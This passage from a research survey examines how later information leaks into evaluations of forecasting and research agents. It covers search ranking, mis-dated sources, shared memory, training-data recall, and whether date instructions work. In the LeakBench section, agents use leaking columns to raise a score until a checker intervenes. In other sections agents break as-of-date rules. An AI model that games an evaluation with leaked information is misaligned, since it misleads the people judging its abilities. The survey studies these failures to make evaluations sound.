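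Deleting late pages does not remove ranking bias, because the bias affects which old pages appear. Suppose that by 1 June 2025 local newspapers had published 20 articles warning that Northport's tram would be delayed and 20 predicting that it would open on time. A search on that day might have returned five of each. After the tram opened late, people went back to the warnings and shared them, so the same search now returns nine warnings and one optimistic article. A filter will keep all ten, since each article is old and unchanged. But an agent that treats them as a fair sample will conclude that most observers expected a delay. Deleting more pages cannot restore the optimistic articles that the search left out.

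This also fails Fonseca's proposed test, which requires an agent to make the same decision in any two worlds that are identical up to the as-of date. If the tram had opened on time, the same 40 articles would have existed, but today's search might have returned mostly the optimistic ones.

Ranking bias can remain even if the evaluator saved the pages before the outcome was known. Wang and colleagues describe BTF-2, a benchmark that searches a fixed collection of such pages but ranks them with live Google search. Its developers acknowledge that this ranking may leak later information. Search engines also generate result titles and snippets at the time of the search, so even the description of an old page may reflect later events.

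### The Tesla query

Agents that search the open web often write the date limit into their queries themselves, but this may not keep later information out, as the Tesla case mentioned earlier shows. Jiang and colleagues gave their 86 equity-research tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's coding agent Codex with access to the public web. The instructions stated each task's as-of date. The Tesla task asked about deliveries in the second quarter of 2026, as of 24 March, a week before that quarter began. The agent dated its query correctly but still received the 2 July source with the actual figures.

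Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to missing dates, updated pages and retrospective articles. Since the Tesla source was dated, a filter that read the date correctly would have removed the page. Either the search engine had recorded a different date for the page, or it never applied the date limit. An agent can't tell which, because it controls only the wording of the query.

Another task, with an as-of date of 29 April, asked for Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending on 30 June, and the search results included the company's 29 July earnings release, which reported revenue of about $90 billion. Altogether, 49 of the 86 runs (57%) received at least one source explicitly dated after the as-of date, including all eight tasks about market prices. This count is a minimum because it excludes runs in which the only leak came from an edited page with an old date.

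### Price tables and citation lists

Some pages change by design. Chai and colleagues cite the Yahoo Finance page with Apple's past share prices. Its address and its date in the search index stay the same, but its table gains a row for every trading day. If a question asks for the highest price Apple's shares will reach on a certain day, the page passes the date filter, and the answer may appear in the search result's snippet before the agent opens the page. League tables, election-poll trackers and exchange-rate charts work similarly. Blocking such a page also removes the older rows, which the agent is entitled to use.

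In academic databases, later information is often one link away. Most of these databases list the papers that have cited a given paper, known as its forward citations. An agent can find a 2024 paper through a correctly dated search and then follow the list to work published in September 2026, because the date limit applies only to the search. The biomedical tasks of Li and colleagues are especially vulnerable, because the agent must re-derive the findings of a recent paper without seeing it. If that paper cites the study that first described its data, the agent can find it in the study's forward citations. Li and colleagues therefore removed forward links from the agents' literature tools. Even a citation count can help an agent, since it shows which of several competing ideas other scientists later took up.

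There is little evidence on how much forward citations affect results. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do academic research, tested this by adding publication-date limits to the agents' instructions. Retrieval accuracy changed only from 25.18% to 25.27%, and the paper concludes that forward citations had a negligible effect. But the citations were still available through the tools, so accuracy would also have stayed about the same if the agents had ignored the limits and kept using later papers.

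### The agent's own memory

An agent can also receive later information from its own earlier work. Many harnesses save notes from one session for the next, or cache tool replies and reuse them when the agent repeats a request. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on the Northport tram at two as-of dates, 1 June and 1 December 2025, and both sessions share a notes file. If the December session runs first, the agent may note that the line opened on 14 November. In the June session, it can then read that date in the notes, even if its search tool returns nothing from after 1 June.

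Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, studied this problem in search systems that learn from past queries. They distinguish three clocks:

- The **content clock** c(a) gives the time at which a document a entered the searchable collection.
- The **observation clock** o(e) gives the time at which the system observed an event e, such as an earlier query and its results.
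- The **materialization clock** μ(M) gives the time at which someone built the memory M, for example a cache or a user profile, from those events.

For a query q with as-of date t, every document and every remembered event that affects the result must satisfy

c(a) ≤ t and o(e) < o(q)

A date filter on documents enforces only the first condition. Neither condition uses the materialization clock, because you can't tell what a memory contains from the date it was built. A cache built today is valid if each entry has an observation time and the system hides entries later than the as-of date. A cache built before the test began may already contain such entries. A note that condenses several events counts as available only once the latest event has happened, just as an edited page counts as available only once its latest edit has been made.

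In the Northport test, the observation time has to be the date that a session simulates. Even if the evaluator runs the December session before the June session, the notes from the December session are still dated after the June session.

To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues took three collections of tables and texts and put the queries for each in an artificial order. After each query, the system stored the 50 documents its search ranked highest. For each new query, it found up to 32 similar queries and moved the documents stored with them up the ranking. The researchers compared three versions: one without memory, one that could use only earlier queries, and one that could also use later queries. The documents, search method and number of memory slots stayed the same.

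Recall here means the share of all relevant documents that appeared in the top 100 results. Access to later queries raised recall by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points over the version with only earlier queries. The gain appeared in all 12 combinations of collection, query order and search method, and was too large to be chance in each.

When this memory could draw only on earlier queries, the system found fewer relevant documents than it did with no memory. Including later queries made this loss look 32.7% to 48.4% smaller. In the most extreme case, memory lowered recall by about 10.8 points, but a test that included later queries would have shown a drop of only about 5.6. A developer relying on such a test might keep a component that makes the system worse.

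The researchers also tested a memory that helps, by simulating users who click on every relevant document. Earlier clicks raised recall by 4.65 to 18.96 points. Later clicks added another 4.11 to 9.58 points, so the leak inflated the memory's measured benefit.

The size of the leak depended on the order of the queries. Access to just the next ten queries raised recall by 0.65 to 1.36 points when similar queries came in bursts, but made no clear difference when the order was random. Queries near the start of a sequence gained the most. The average gain was 7.26 points a fifth of the way through and 1.43 points four-fifths of the way through. An evaluator who shares one memory across many as-of dates should therefore expect the earliest dates to benefit most. The effect also appeared, at 2.72 points, in a set of technical questions arranged by the dates people asked them, so it was not just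 a product of the artificial sequences.

These experiments tested document search, not forecasting, and the first kind of memory stored only which documents had ranked highly for each query. An agent's notes can include the outcome itself, so their effect on a forecast could be much larger than a few points of recall.

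## What the model already remembers

An evaluator can delete an agent's notes and caches before each run, but can't delete what the model learned in training. Suppose the evaluator gives the Northport question to a model whose training data runs to early 2026. The search tool returns exactly what a search on 1 June 2025 would have returned. The agent finds only the April and May articles, but it still answers 1%, because its training data included reports of the opening in November. Every item in the record of the run dates from before the as-of date.

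Filtering an agent's tools controls only which replies enter the model's context. It doesn't change what the model learned in training, before the run started. Telling the model to forget later events doesn't change what it learned either, because the instruction only adds text to the context.

Reading the agent's reasoning is a weak check for memory leakage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a scan of reasoning texts for events after the as-of date, but notes that finding none can't rule out leakage. A model's forecasts may reflect later facts that its reasoning never mentions, which is why *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measures leakage by Brier scores rather than by what the model writes. Larger models also carry more risk, because the amount of knowledge a model memorises grows roughly with the logarithm of its number of parameters (the values that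 training adjusts).

### Why the training cutoff is only a rough guide

Chi and colleagues drop questions that opened before a model's training cutoff, but they call that date "only a coarse proxy" for what the model's weights contain.

Developers use "cutoff" to mean different things. Anthropic publishes two dates per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. An evaluator who took January as the training cutoff would wrongly treat the next six months of news as unseen. In a later edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the two dates are five months apart for two of the three models listed and identical for the third.

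A published training cutoff may also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers later collect data on users' preferences, which can add a few newer facts to the model. Developers can also resume pretraining on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), this improved five of six small models' answers to questions about events after their original cutoffs and made the sixth model's slightly worse. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, though one model gained 0.09.

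Coverage also varies by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates a separate cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia, by checking which dated version of its documents a model predicts best. For many models, the estimates were far from the developer's stated cutoff, because training data often contains several copies of a document from different times and new web crawls collect many old pages.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for the boundary with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, each with an answer that was hard to guess beforehand. They ordered the questions by date and searched for points where a model's score dropped sharply.

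| Model | Developer's date | Sharp drops in score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, averaging 1.25 out of 2 before the first drop, 0.93 between the drops, and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a more limited selection of newer text. Evaluators can't treat the thinly covered period as safe, because the newer text may contain the answer to any given question. Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

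A model can also score low on events it remembers, because developers train many models to decline questions about events after a stated date. Paleka and colleagues found a possible case in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't be sure that it remembered the date, because newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit and the model could have guessed the day.

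The safest boundary is the model's release date, since the weights can't contain anything later, although the product around the model still can. The standing instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Using the release date also excludes months of usable questions, so Paleka and colleagues suggest a compromise, a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff.

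Li and colleagues used one date boundary for all eight models in their biomedical benchmark. The models' stated cutoffs run from September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so they accepted only papers that first appeared in any form after June 2026. This excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints. The boundary leaves a nine-month buffer for Qwen, but almost none for Claude Opus 5.5 on papers from July.

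### Asking for the answer without tools

A more direct approach is a closed-book probe, in which the evaluator asks the model for the outcome without giving it any tools. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 on 2,000 such questions about financial markets between January 2022 and June 2023, for example what Nvidia's closing price was on 15 March 2022. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how markets reacted to particular events.

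These scores slightly overstate exact recall, because the probe gave half a point for a price within 3% or for the right direction of a trend. The probe also lacks matching questions from after the training cutoff, which would show how much a model can get by guessing. A larger limitation is that any probe of this kind can show that a model can produce a fact when asked, but not that the model used the fact in a forecast.

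Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, connect the two. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They then read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the three words and defined its Lookahead Propensity as

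LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model predicts a direction, and a value near 0 means it abstains. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up roughly 318%. Given only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

In a second prompt, the model read a news headline and judged whether it was good, neutral or bad for the share price, scored as +1, 0 or −1. Using 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, Gao and colleagues estimated

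next-day return = β₁ · forecast + β₂ · LAP + β₃ · (forecast × LAP) + other terms

β₃ was positive, meaning the forecasts predicted returns better where recall was more likely. A forecast one step higher went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher where it was 1. Raising LAP by one standard deviation strengthened the forecast's effect by about 32% of its average size. When the model instead predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of their earnings calls, the increase was 12%.

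LAP seems to measure what the model learned in training. It was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the headlines up to December 2023, the model's training cutoff, but below 0.0001 for all 7,806 queries about 2024. Because LAP is practically zero after the cutoff, there is no variation from which to estimate β₃ for that period. The positive β₃ before the cutoff may partly reflect more informative headlines rather than memory, since LAP was highest in 2020, when the news covered companies' share prices heavily. Even if memory fully explains the positive β₃, the test detects only that memory influences the forecasts, not how much it inflates their accuracy.

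### Comparing results before and after the training cutoff

Another approach is to run the same agent in two periods, one covered by the training data and one after it, and measure how much worse it does in the second. Li, Zeng and colleagues tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, on shares in the Nasdaq-100 index. They chose two half-years in which the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in the middle of 2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a risk-free rate by its volatility, were 51% to 62% lower.

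Memory is a plausible cause, and a further experiment shows that it can produce this pattern. The researchers trained two small models on financial data that included the test period. The models' accuracy in that period rose from 52% to 72% and from 55% to 77%, while their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. But a trading agent can also do worse in a new period because its developers tuned it to work well on old ones.

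Benhenda makes the same kind of comparison in *Look-Ahead-Bench* and adds simple trading rules that have no memory. The figures below are returns in percentage points above or below the return from buying and holding five technology stocks.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
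| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Following moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The three standard models lost 15 to 22 points. Pitinf-Large, a commercial model built to contain no information from after January 2020, lost none, which fits the memory explanation. But three rules that have no memory also moved by about ten points, two down and one up, so market differences between the two periods could explain a large part of the standard models' decline. The benchmark covers only five stocks and one pair of periods. Benhenda calls it a proof of concept and recommends at least 20 to 30 stocks and four or more periods.

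A before-and-after comparison can also miss memory. In Gao and colleagues' headline data, the model's forecasts had about twice as much effect in 2024 as before the training cutoff (0.44 against 0.21 percentage points). An evaluator who looked only at those two numbers would find no sign of leakage.

### Changing the date

The fake-date test avoids comparing different periods. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev of Russia's central bank gave a model pairs of prompts with the same economic figures but different dates. In one pair, the first prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005 and the second as 15 February 2030. Both listed an American interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. Both also included an instruction to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and a request to forecast the interest rate a year ahead. A model that followed the instruction should give the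 same spread of forecasts for both dates, because the information it may use is the same.

The researchers repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and for three quantities (the interest rate, inflation and growth), with 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for every quantity. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models forecast lower interest rates, inflation and growth under the real date than under the fake one. Their explanations under the real date usually treated the figures as the start of a recession.

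DeepSeek-V3.1 often reached that conclusion without mentioning any later event, and its argument looked sound by itself. The only reason for suspicion was that in the 2030 forecasts, it treated inflation as a greater concern when given the same figures.

Failing the test doesn't prove memory leakage, because a model may react to a date for other reasons. For example, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, though large gaps remained when the researchers reran the growth test with matching months. Passing doesn't rule out leakage either, since a model could use later knowledge equally under both dates. The test also measures only how much forecasts change with the date, not whether memory made them more accurate.

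### Does memory steer the search?

All these methods examine answers, but memory could also influence what an agent looks up, even if every document it opens predates the as-of date. For example, an agent that remembers which company went on to grow faster might investigate that company first, and then cite only filings from before that date.

Ye therefore separates three kinds of integrity. Data integrity means that the evidence was available by the as-of date. Policy integrity means that later knowledge does not steer the agent's actions. Output integrity means that the final claims and citations keep to the same cutoff.

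In each of the audit's 48 tasks, the agent had to predict which of two public companies would grow its revenue faster in the next financial year. One task compared the chipmaker AMD with Amazon as of 28 February 2018. The agents could search only company filings, and the tools withheld everything dated on or after the task's as-of date. Each agent did every task twice, once with the real names and once with labels such as "Company_A". The dates and figures stayed the same.

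Before these runs, Ye measured what each model remembered by asking for the later revenue figures without tools and counting answers within 5% as correct. Qwen3.8 27B answered 124 of 252 questions correctly (49.2%). DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got five wordings of each question instead of two, averaged 0.84 out of 1. Qwen remembered one company in the pair better than the other in 28 tasks, and DeepSeek did in 20.

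Ye predicted that real names would draw the agent towards the better-remembered company. If x₁ is the number of tool calls about that company and x₂ the number about the other, the balance of the search is

a = (x₁ − x₂) / (x₁ + x₂)

and the shift is the average of a(real names) − a(anonymised) over the tasks. Ye calculated it for tool calls and for three other measures of effort. A step here is one response from the model, which can contain several calls, and the brackets hold 95% intervals.

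| Measure | Qwen, 28 tasks | DeepSeek, 20 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| First five steps | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.03) | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.03) |
| All tool calls | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.09) |
| All steps | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.04) | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Sources opened | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.05) |

The predicted shift was positive, meaning toward the company the model remembered better. Qwen showed no clear shift, and DeepSeek's search moved away from that company. DeepSeek's reversal persisted when Ye left out any one company, pair or revenue figure.

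DeepSeek may not have looked up what it already knew. With real names, it made 6.9 fewer calls per task about the better-remembered company and 2.3 fewer about the other. But the follow-up described earlier, in which Ye gave DeepSeek one company's true future revenue, offers only weak support for this explanation, because DeepSeek's search hardly changed. Its final choice moved towards that company in 17 tasks, away in four, and stayed the same in 27. Ye does not settle what caused the reversal.

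DeepSeek's strong recall did not clearly help it. It chose the right company in 29 of 48 tasks whether the names were real or anonymised, while Qwen chose correctly in 36 with real names and 31 with anonymised ones. A model can evidently remember an outcome without using it in a task.

The audit covers two models in one field, and many tasks share companies. Ye also selected the tasks based partly on Qwen's recall, then used the same set for DeepSeek. In a simulation, the first-five-steps measure almost always detected memory's influence when memory redirected a tenth of the steps in every task, but only a third of the time when this happened in just 30% of the tasks.

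### Hiding the names

The most serious limitation is that the models could often still recognise the companies in the anonymised runs. Ye gave each model three anonymised passages per company and asked which company they described. Qwen named the right one in 65.6% of cases and DeepSeek in 79.2%. With a list of candidates to choose from, both exceeded 90%. Each model recognised at least one of the two companies in 44 of the 48 tasks. The comparison therefore shows the effect of making companies harder to recognise, and it may understate the influence of memory.

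Some evaluators anonymise tasks to prevent memory leakage, but replacing "Amazon" with "Company_B" does little if the filing still describes an online shop that rents out computing power. Removing such descriptions and the exact figures would hide the company better, but it would also remove the evidence that the agent is supposed to analyse. Gao and colleagues also regard masking as a partial remedy.

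Anonymising a task can also make it harder or easier for reasons unrelated to leakage. With a name, the agent can draw on legitimate background knowledge from before the as-of date, so Qwen's lower score without names doesn't necessarily mean it had been recalling outcomes. Benhenda cites an earlier study in which hiding company names improved a model's predictions, because the model's associations with a company had distracted it from the news.

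### Why a tool-call rate needs a memory check

If every tool worked as designed, the tools withheld all later filings, so Ye's agents had a tool-call leakage rate of zero in the paired runs. But one model could recall about half of the later revenue figures and the other could recall most of them, which readers would not learn from the leakage rate alone.

Memory of the outcomes can also contribute little to a model's score. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models which proteins would enter a first clinical trial as drug targets for a given disease in the following year. They scored the rankings by the chance that a model places a protein that did enter a trial above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Without tools, the models scored between 0.72 and 0.77, and their scores fell by at most 0.035 after their training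 cutoffs, when they could not have remembered the trials.

The researchers then gave the models evidence from a biomedical database. A version restricted to the as-of date barely improved their scores, but with the newest version, scores after the training cutoffs rose to between 0.80 and 0.94. For most of the correct answers, the evidence included a record of the trial the model was supposed to predict. Testing only the models' memory would not have revealed this leakage. The result applies to models with up to 70 billion parameters that answered only yes or no, and larger models may remember more.

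Neither measurement can therefore replace the other. A tool-call rate should be reported with a measure of what the same model remembers about the same questions, such as its score on a closed-book test of the outcomes. Both should be measured again when the model changes, because memory can alter the rate. DeepSeek made an average of 22.6 tool calls per task when it saw real company names and 28.9 when it didn't. Two leaking calls would be 8.8% of the calls in the first case and 6.9% in the second.

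## Why telling the agent to ignore later information fails

The easiest way to impose an as-of date is to write it into the agent's instructions. For the Northport question, an evaluator could add "Today is 1 June 2025. Use only information available by this date" and leave the search tool unchanged. This takes a minute and can be done with any model.

The argument against relying on such an instruction has five premises:

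1. An instruction changes what the model reads before it starts work, not what a tool returns.
2. An agent often can't tell when an item became available until it has read the item.
3. Whatever the agent has read stays in its context for the rest of the run.
4. A model can't switch off facts it learned in training.
5. A test that scores accuracy rewards an agent for using later information.

Premises 1 to 3 concern exposure. If they hold, even an agent that follows the instruction perfectly will receive later information, because it must read an item before it can recognise that the item should be ignored. Premises 4 and 5, which concern influence, are more open to dispute, and the evidence on them varies by model.

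### Obeying the instruction during a search

Premise 1 needs a qualification, because an agent writes its own queries and an instruction can affect the replies indirectly, for example by prompting the agent to add a date limit. Without special training, agents seldom do this. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on Chinese legal questions, most of which named a year because the right answer depends on which version of a law was in force. Each of the two test sets had more than 500 questions that named a year, but four existing agents wrote only 97 to 227 queries that mentioned a time. Even the highest count is less than one such query for every two questions. A query with a date can also still return later information, as the Tesla case showed.

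Premise 2 is strongest on the open web. The Northport agent can follow its instruction exactly and still learn the outcome, because the project page is dated 2023. The premise is much weaker for a well-labelled database, where the agent can filter records by publication date before reading them.

Premise 3 follows from how the agent loop works. A harness can delete a reply from the context, but then the harness is enforcing the limit, not the instruction. Without that deletion, an agent that notices a late item can only try to discount it, which is hard. Before opening the project page, the Northport agent would have answered 40%. To obey its instruction afterwards, it must work out what it would have said without the page. It might return to 40%, or it might settle on 30% because the signalling delays now look more serious. The 30% forecast would score 0.09 instead of 0.16, and its stated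 reasons would look legitimate.

### Can a model set aside what it remembers?

Researchers can test premise 4 separately by giving a model no tools, so that any later information in its answer must come from memory. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, did this with several kinds of task. One set of 1,757 questions asked for the share price of a large American technology company one year after the as-of date. The researchers first checked whether the model could recall the price when it had no date limit, and they counted only the prices it knew. A forecast then counted as leaked if

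|forecast − actual later price| / price on the as-of date < 0.03

If a stock cost $100 on the as-of date and $150 a year later, any forecast between $147 and $153 would count as leaked. The table shows the proportion of forecasts that leaked under each of five kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As-of date only | 86.6% | 86.6% | 36.2% |
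| Date and an instruction to use nothing later | 7.2% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Date and "think step by step" | 5.4% | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| Date and one worked example | 69.7% | 70.5% | 11.5% |
| Date, then a check of its own answer | 5.4% | 26.0% | 6.6% |

Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that instructions have no effect. One extra sentence removed most of the leaks from two of the three models. But the 3% rule flags only forecasts that nearly match the true price. A model that had memorized the true price of $150 and answered $140 would pass, even though it could predict the sharp rise from memory.

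The instruction also made some forecasts worse. Liu and colleagues compared each forecast with human analysts' predictions. With the instruction, GPT-4o's average distance from the analysts' predictions grew from about $72 to $491, so it avoided the true price partly by giving implausible forecasts. Gemini's distance hardly changed ($78 and $85), which shows that a model can leak less without forecasting worse.

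The instruction also works less well when the event is closer to the as-of date. Liu and colleagues asked for the dates of about 300 unforeseeable events, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. Again they counted only events that the model could date correctly without a date limit. When told to use nothing later than the as-of date, GPT-4o still gave the correct date 38.0% of the time if the event was a week away, 9.5% if it was a month away, and 3.5% if it was a year away. The high rate at short intervals matters for forecasting because many forecasting questions close within weeks.

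For answers that contain several facts, *ExAnte* splits the text into n separate claims and calculates

leakage of one answer = (claims that became verifiable only after the as-of date) / n

leakage of a dataset = (answers with at least one such claim) / (all answers)

Suppose a model lists five facts about Apple as of the end of 2016, and one of them concerns a later product. The answer's leakage is 0.2, but the dataset figure counts it as a full leak. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of leaking, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of five-claim answers would contain at least one leak. The dataset figure therefore rises with the number of claims per answer, even if the model keeps to the date equally well. Both figures measure leakage in what the model wrote, which is different from a leakage rate over tool calls.

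#### Wording and placement

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* reports that models leaked less when the prompt stated the limit explicitly ("Use only information available before May 1, 2009") than when it only told the model to assume a date ("Assume today is May 1, 2009"). They also leaked less when the limit came before the question than after it.

The paper concludes that a prompt steers a model towards a period but doesn't make it check each fact against the date. The effect of wording supports this only moderately, because "Assume today is" is more ambiguous and doesn't explicitly forbid anything. The effect of placement is stronger evidence, because the sentence is the same in both positions, and a model that checked every claim against the limit should behave the same wherever the limit appeared.

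#### Making the model restate the limit

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to strengthen the instruction by having the model write two short sentences before its answer. The model states its as-of date in the first and recalls relevant facts known by that date, with their years, in the second.

The test used 900 historical events from the 13th century onwards, all of which the model could date correctly. Each prompt set the as-of year between zero and nine years before the event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% with both added sentences. However, the correct answer was always "no", so answering "no" every time would have scored 100%.

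Forecasting is harder because the later fact that matters may not appear in the question. Suppose a model is asked, as of 2019, how many people will fly in 2020. If its training data covers the pandemic, it can use that information even though the question doesn't mention it. Asai and colleagues also tested models on multiple-choice questions of this kind, in which a later event changes the answer. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that was right for the as-of date.

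| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Instruction and "think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Instruction and both recall sentences | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Even with the best prompt in the table, the models failed on 30% to 41% of the questions. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up related facts from after the as-of date, which shape the answer. This matters for agents because they usually reason at length between tool calls. But step-by-step reasoning hardly affected gpt-oss-120b, and it helped Llama on the 900 historical events.

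### When later information improves the score

Premise 5 is easiest to test where an agent can see its own score. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a model that predicts, on the day of admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The artificial patient records also contained information unavailable at admission, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed. Each agent examined the data with Python, then chose which columns its model would use. The agents aimed for a high AUROC, the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

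The first test used a simple program with no language model. At each step, the program added whichever column improved the score most, and in all ten runs it ended up with every leaking column. Pursuing a higher score is therefore enough to lead a program to use later information, without any intent to cheat or misunderstanding of medicine.

In August 2026, Bao and colleagues ran two language-model agents under four conditions, ten times each. Each condition after the first added something to the previous one.

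| What the agent received | DeepSeek V3: runs that leaked | GPT-4o: runs that leaked |
|---|---:|---:|
| The goal only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| An instruction to predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| A warning that a checker would look for leaks | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The checker's findings and a chance to correct the model | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

This is close to a direct comparison between a written rule and an enforced one, since the data, tools and step limits stayed the same. The instruction alone barely affected DeepSeek V3 and stopped just over half of GPT-4o's leaks. Feedback from a program that traced each column's source stopped them all, although ten runs without a leak are still compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%.

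Newer models gave a different result. In September 2026, the researchers repeated the first two conditions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both leaked in all ten runs without the instruction and in none of the ten with it. These runs are better documented than the August runs, whose full records no longer exist. A chat test of Claude Fable 5.1 produced no leak in either condition. The best current evidence is that a clear instruction works for this task.

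However, the instruction is unusually easy to follow in this task. A column called "length of stay" obviously contains information from after admission, so the agent can leave it out without looking at its values, and Premise 2 doesn't apply. Bao and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, on the same data with both original and replaced column names, without any instruction about dates. It chose a leaking column in three of five valid runs with the original names, and in all five valid runs with meaningless or misleading names. These are very few runs, and nobody has yet tested whether the September models can follow an instruction to keep to a date when the column names are disguised.

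The results also measure only whether the agents used later information in their final models. The later columns were in the agents' data under every condition, including those with no leaks in the final model, so an evaluator who counted exposure would find much more leakage.

A forecasting agent normally sees no score during a run, but its developer can still favor leakage without intending to. The developer tries several prompts or search tools on past questions and keeps the version with the best Brier score. If one version finds more leaked answers, it will probably score best. Telling the agent to ignore later information doesn't prevent this, because all the versions received the same instruction.

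### An agent that had the date and didn't use it

Telling an agent to ignore later information is unreliable even when the database is well labelled. *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 408 investment-research tasks in a Chinese financial database that holds records from before and after each task's as-of date. The agents write their own queries, so they can retrieve later records unless those queries exclude them.

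In one task, the agent had to identify the main funds run by one manager as of 24 December 2025, counting only appointments disclosed by then. The manager's appointment to one fund took effect on 23 December, but the company didn't disclose it until 25 December. DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved the record with both dates, and they were still in its context when it finished. Its final query checked only whether the appointment was in effect, so its answer wrongly included the fund.

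In the same run, the agent used a column name that didn't exist, received an error message, and corrected the query. When it left out the disclosure date, the query ran without an error and returned a plausible list. Written limits generally have this weakness, because breaching the as-of date usually makes the work go more smoothly, while an ordinary programming mistake often stops it.

This case is a single run, and the evaluator marked its answer wrong, though not necessarily because of this fund. A larger comparison by Bo and colleagues gives a better idea of how common such errors are. They ran two versions of an agent based on GPT-5.5. Both received the dates each task required, but only one also received guidance on how to apply them. Experts then checked 100 tasks completed by both.

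| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks answered correctly | 55 | 44 |
| Tasks with any time-related violation | 54 | 66 |
| Confused when something held with when it became known | 43 | 57 |
| Used today's status in place of the past one | 6 | 19 |
| Reconstructed a past state incorrectly | 27 | 19 |

The guidance helped, but the agent still broke a time rule in more than half of the tasks. Other differences between the prompts may account for some of the improvement. The violations also include errors other than look-ahead leakage, such as using an outdated version of a record. The third row is the closest measure of leakage, and it fell by about a quarter.

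Many of these failures look like mistakes rather than disobedience. To follow "use only what was known on 24 December", the agent has to identify the right date field in each table and apply it before ranking or combining records, at every step. More forceful wording would not help an agent that misunderstood one of the fields. The problem would not show up in the score either, because with guidance, 23 of the 55 correct answers came from work that broke a time rule.

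### A date limit that changed almost nothing

In *ADRA-Bank*, adding a date limit to the agent's prompt barely changed its retrieval accuracy (25.18% to 25.27%). The agent may not have relied on later papers, or it may have ignored the limit, so this result doesn't show whether the instruction works.

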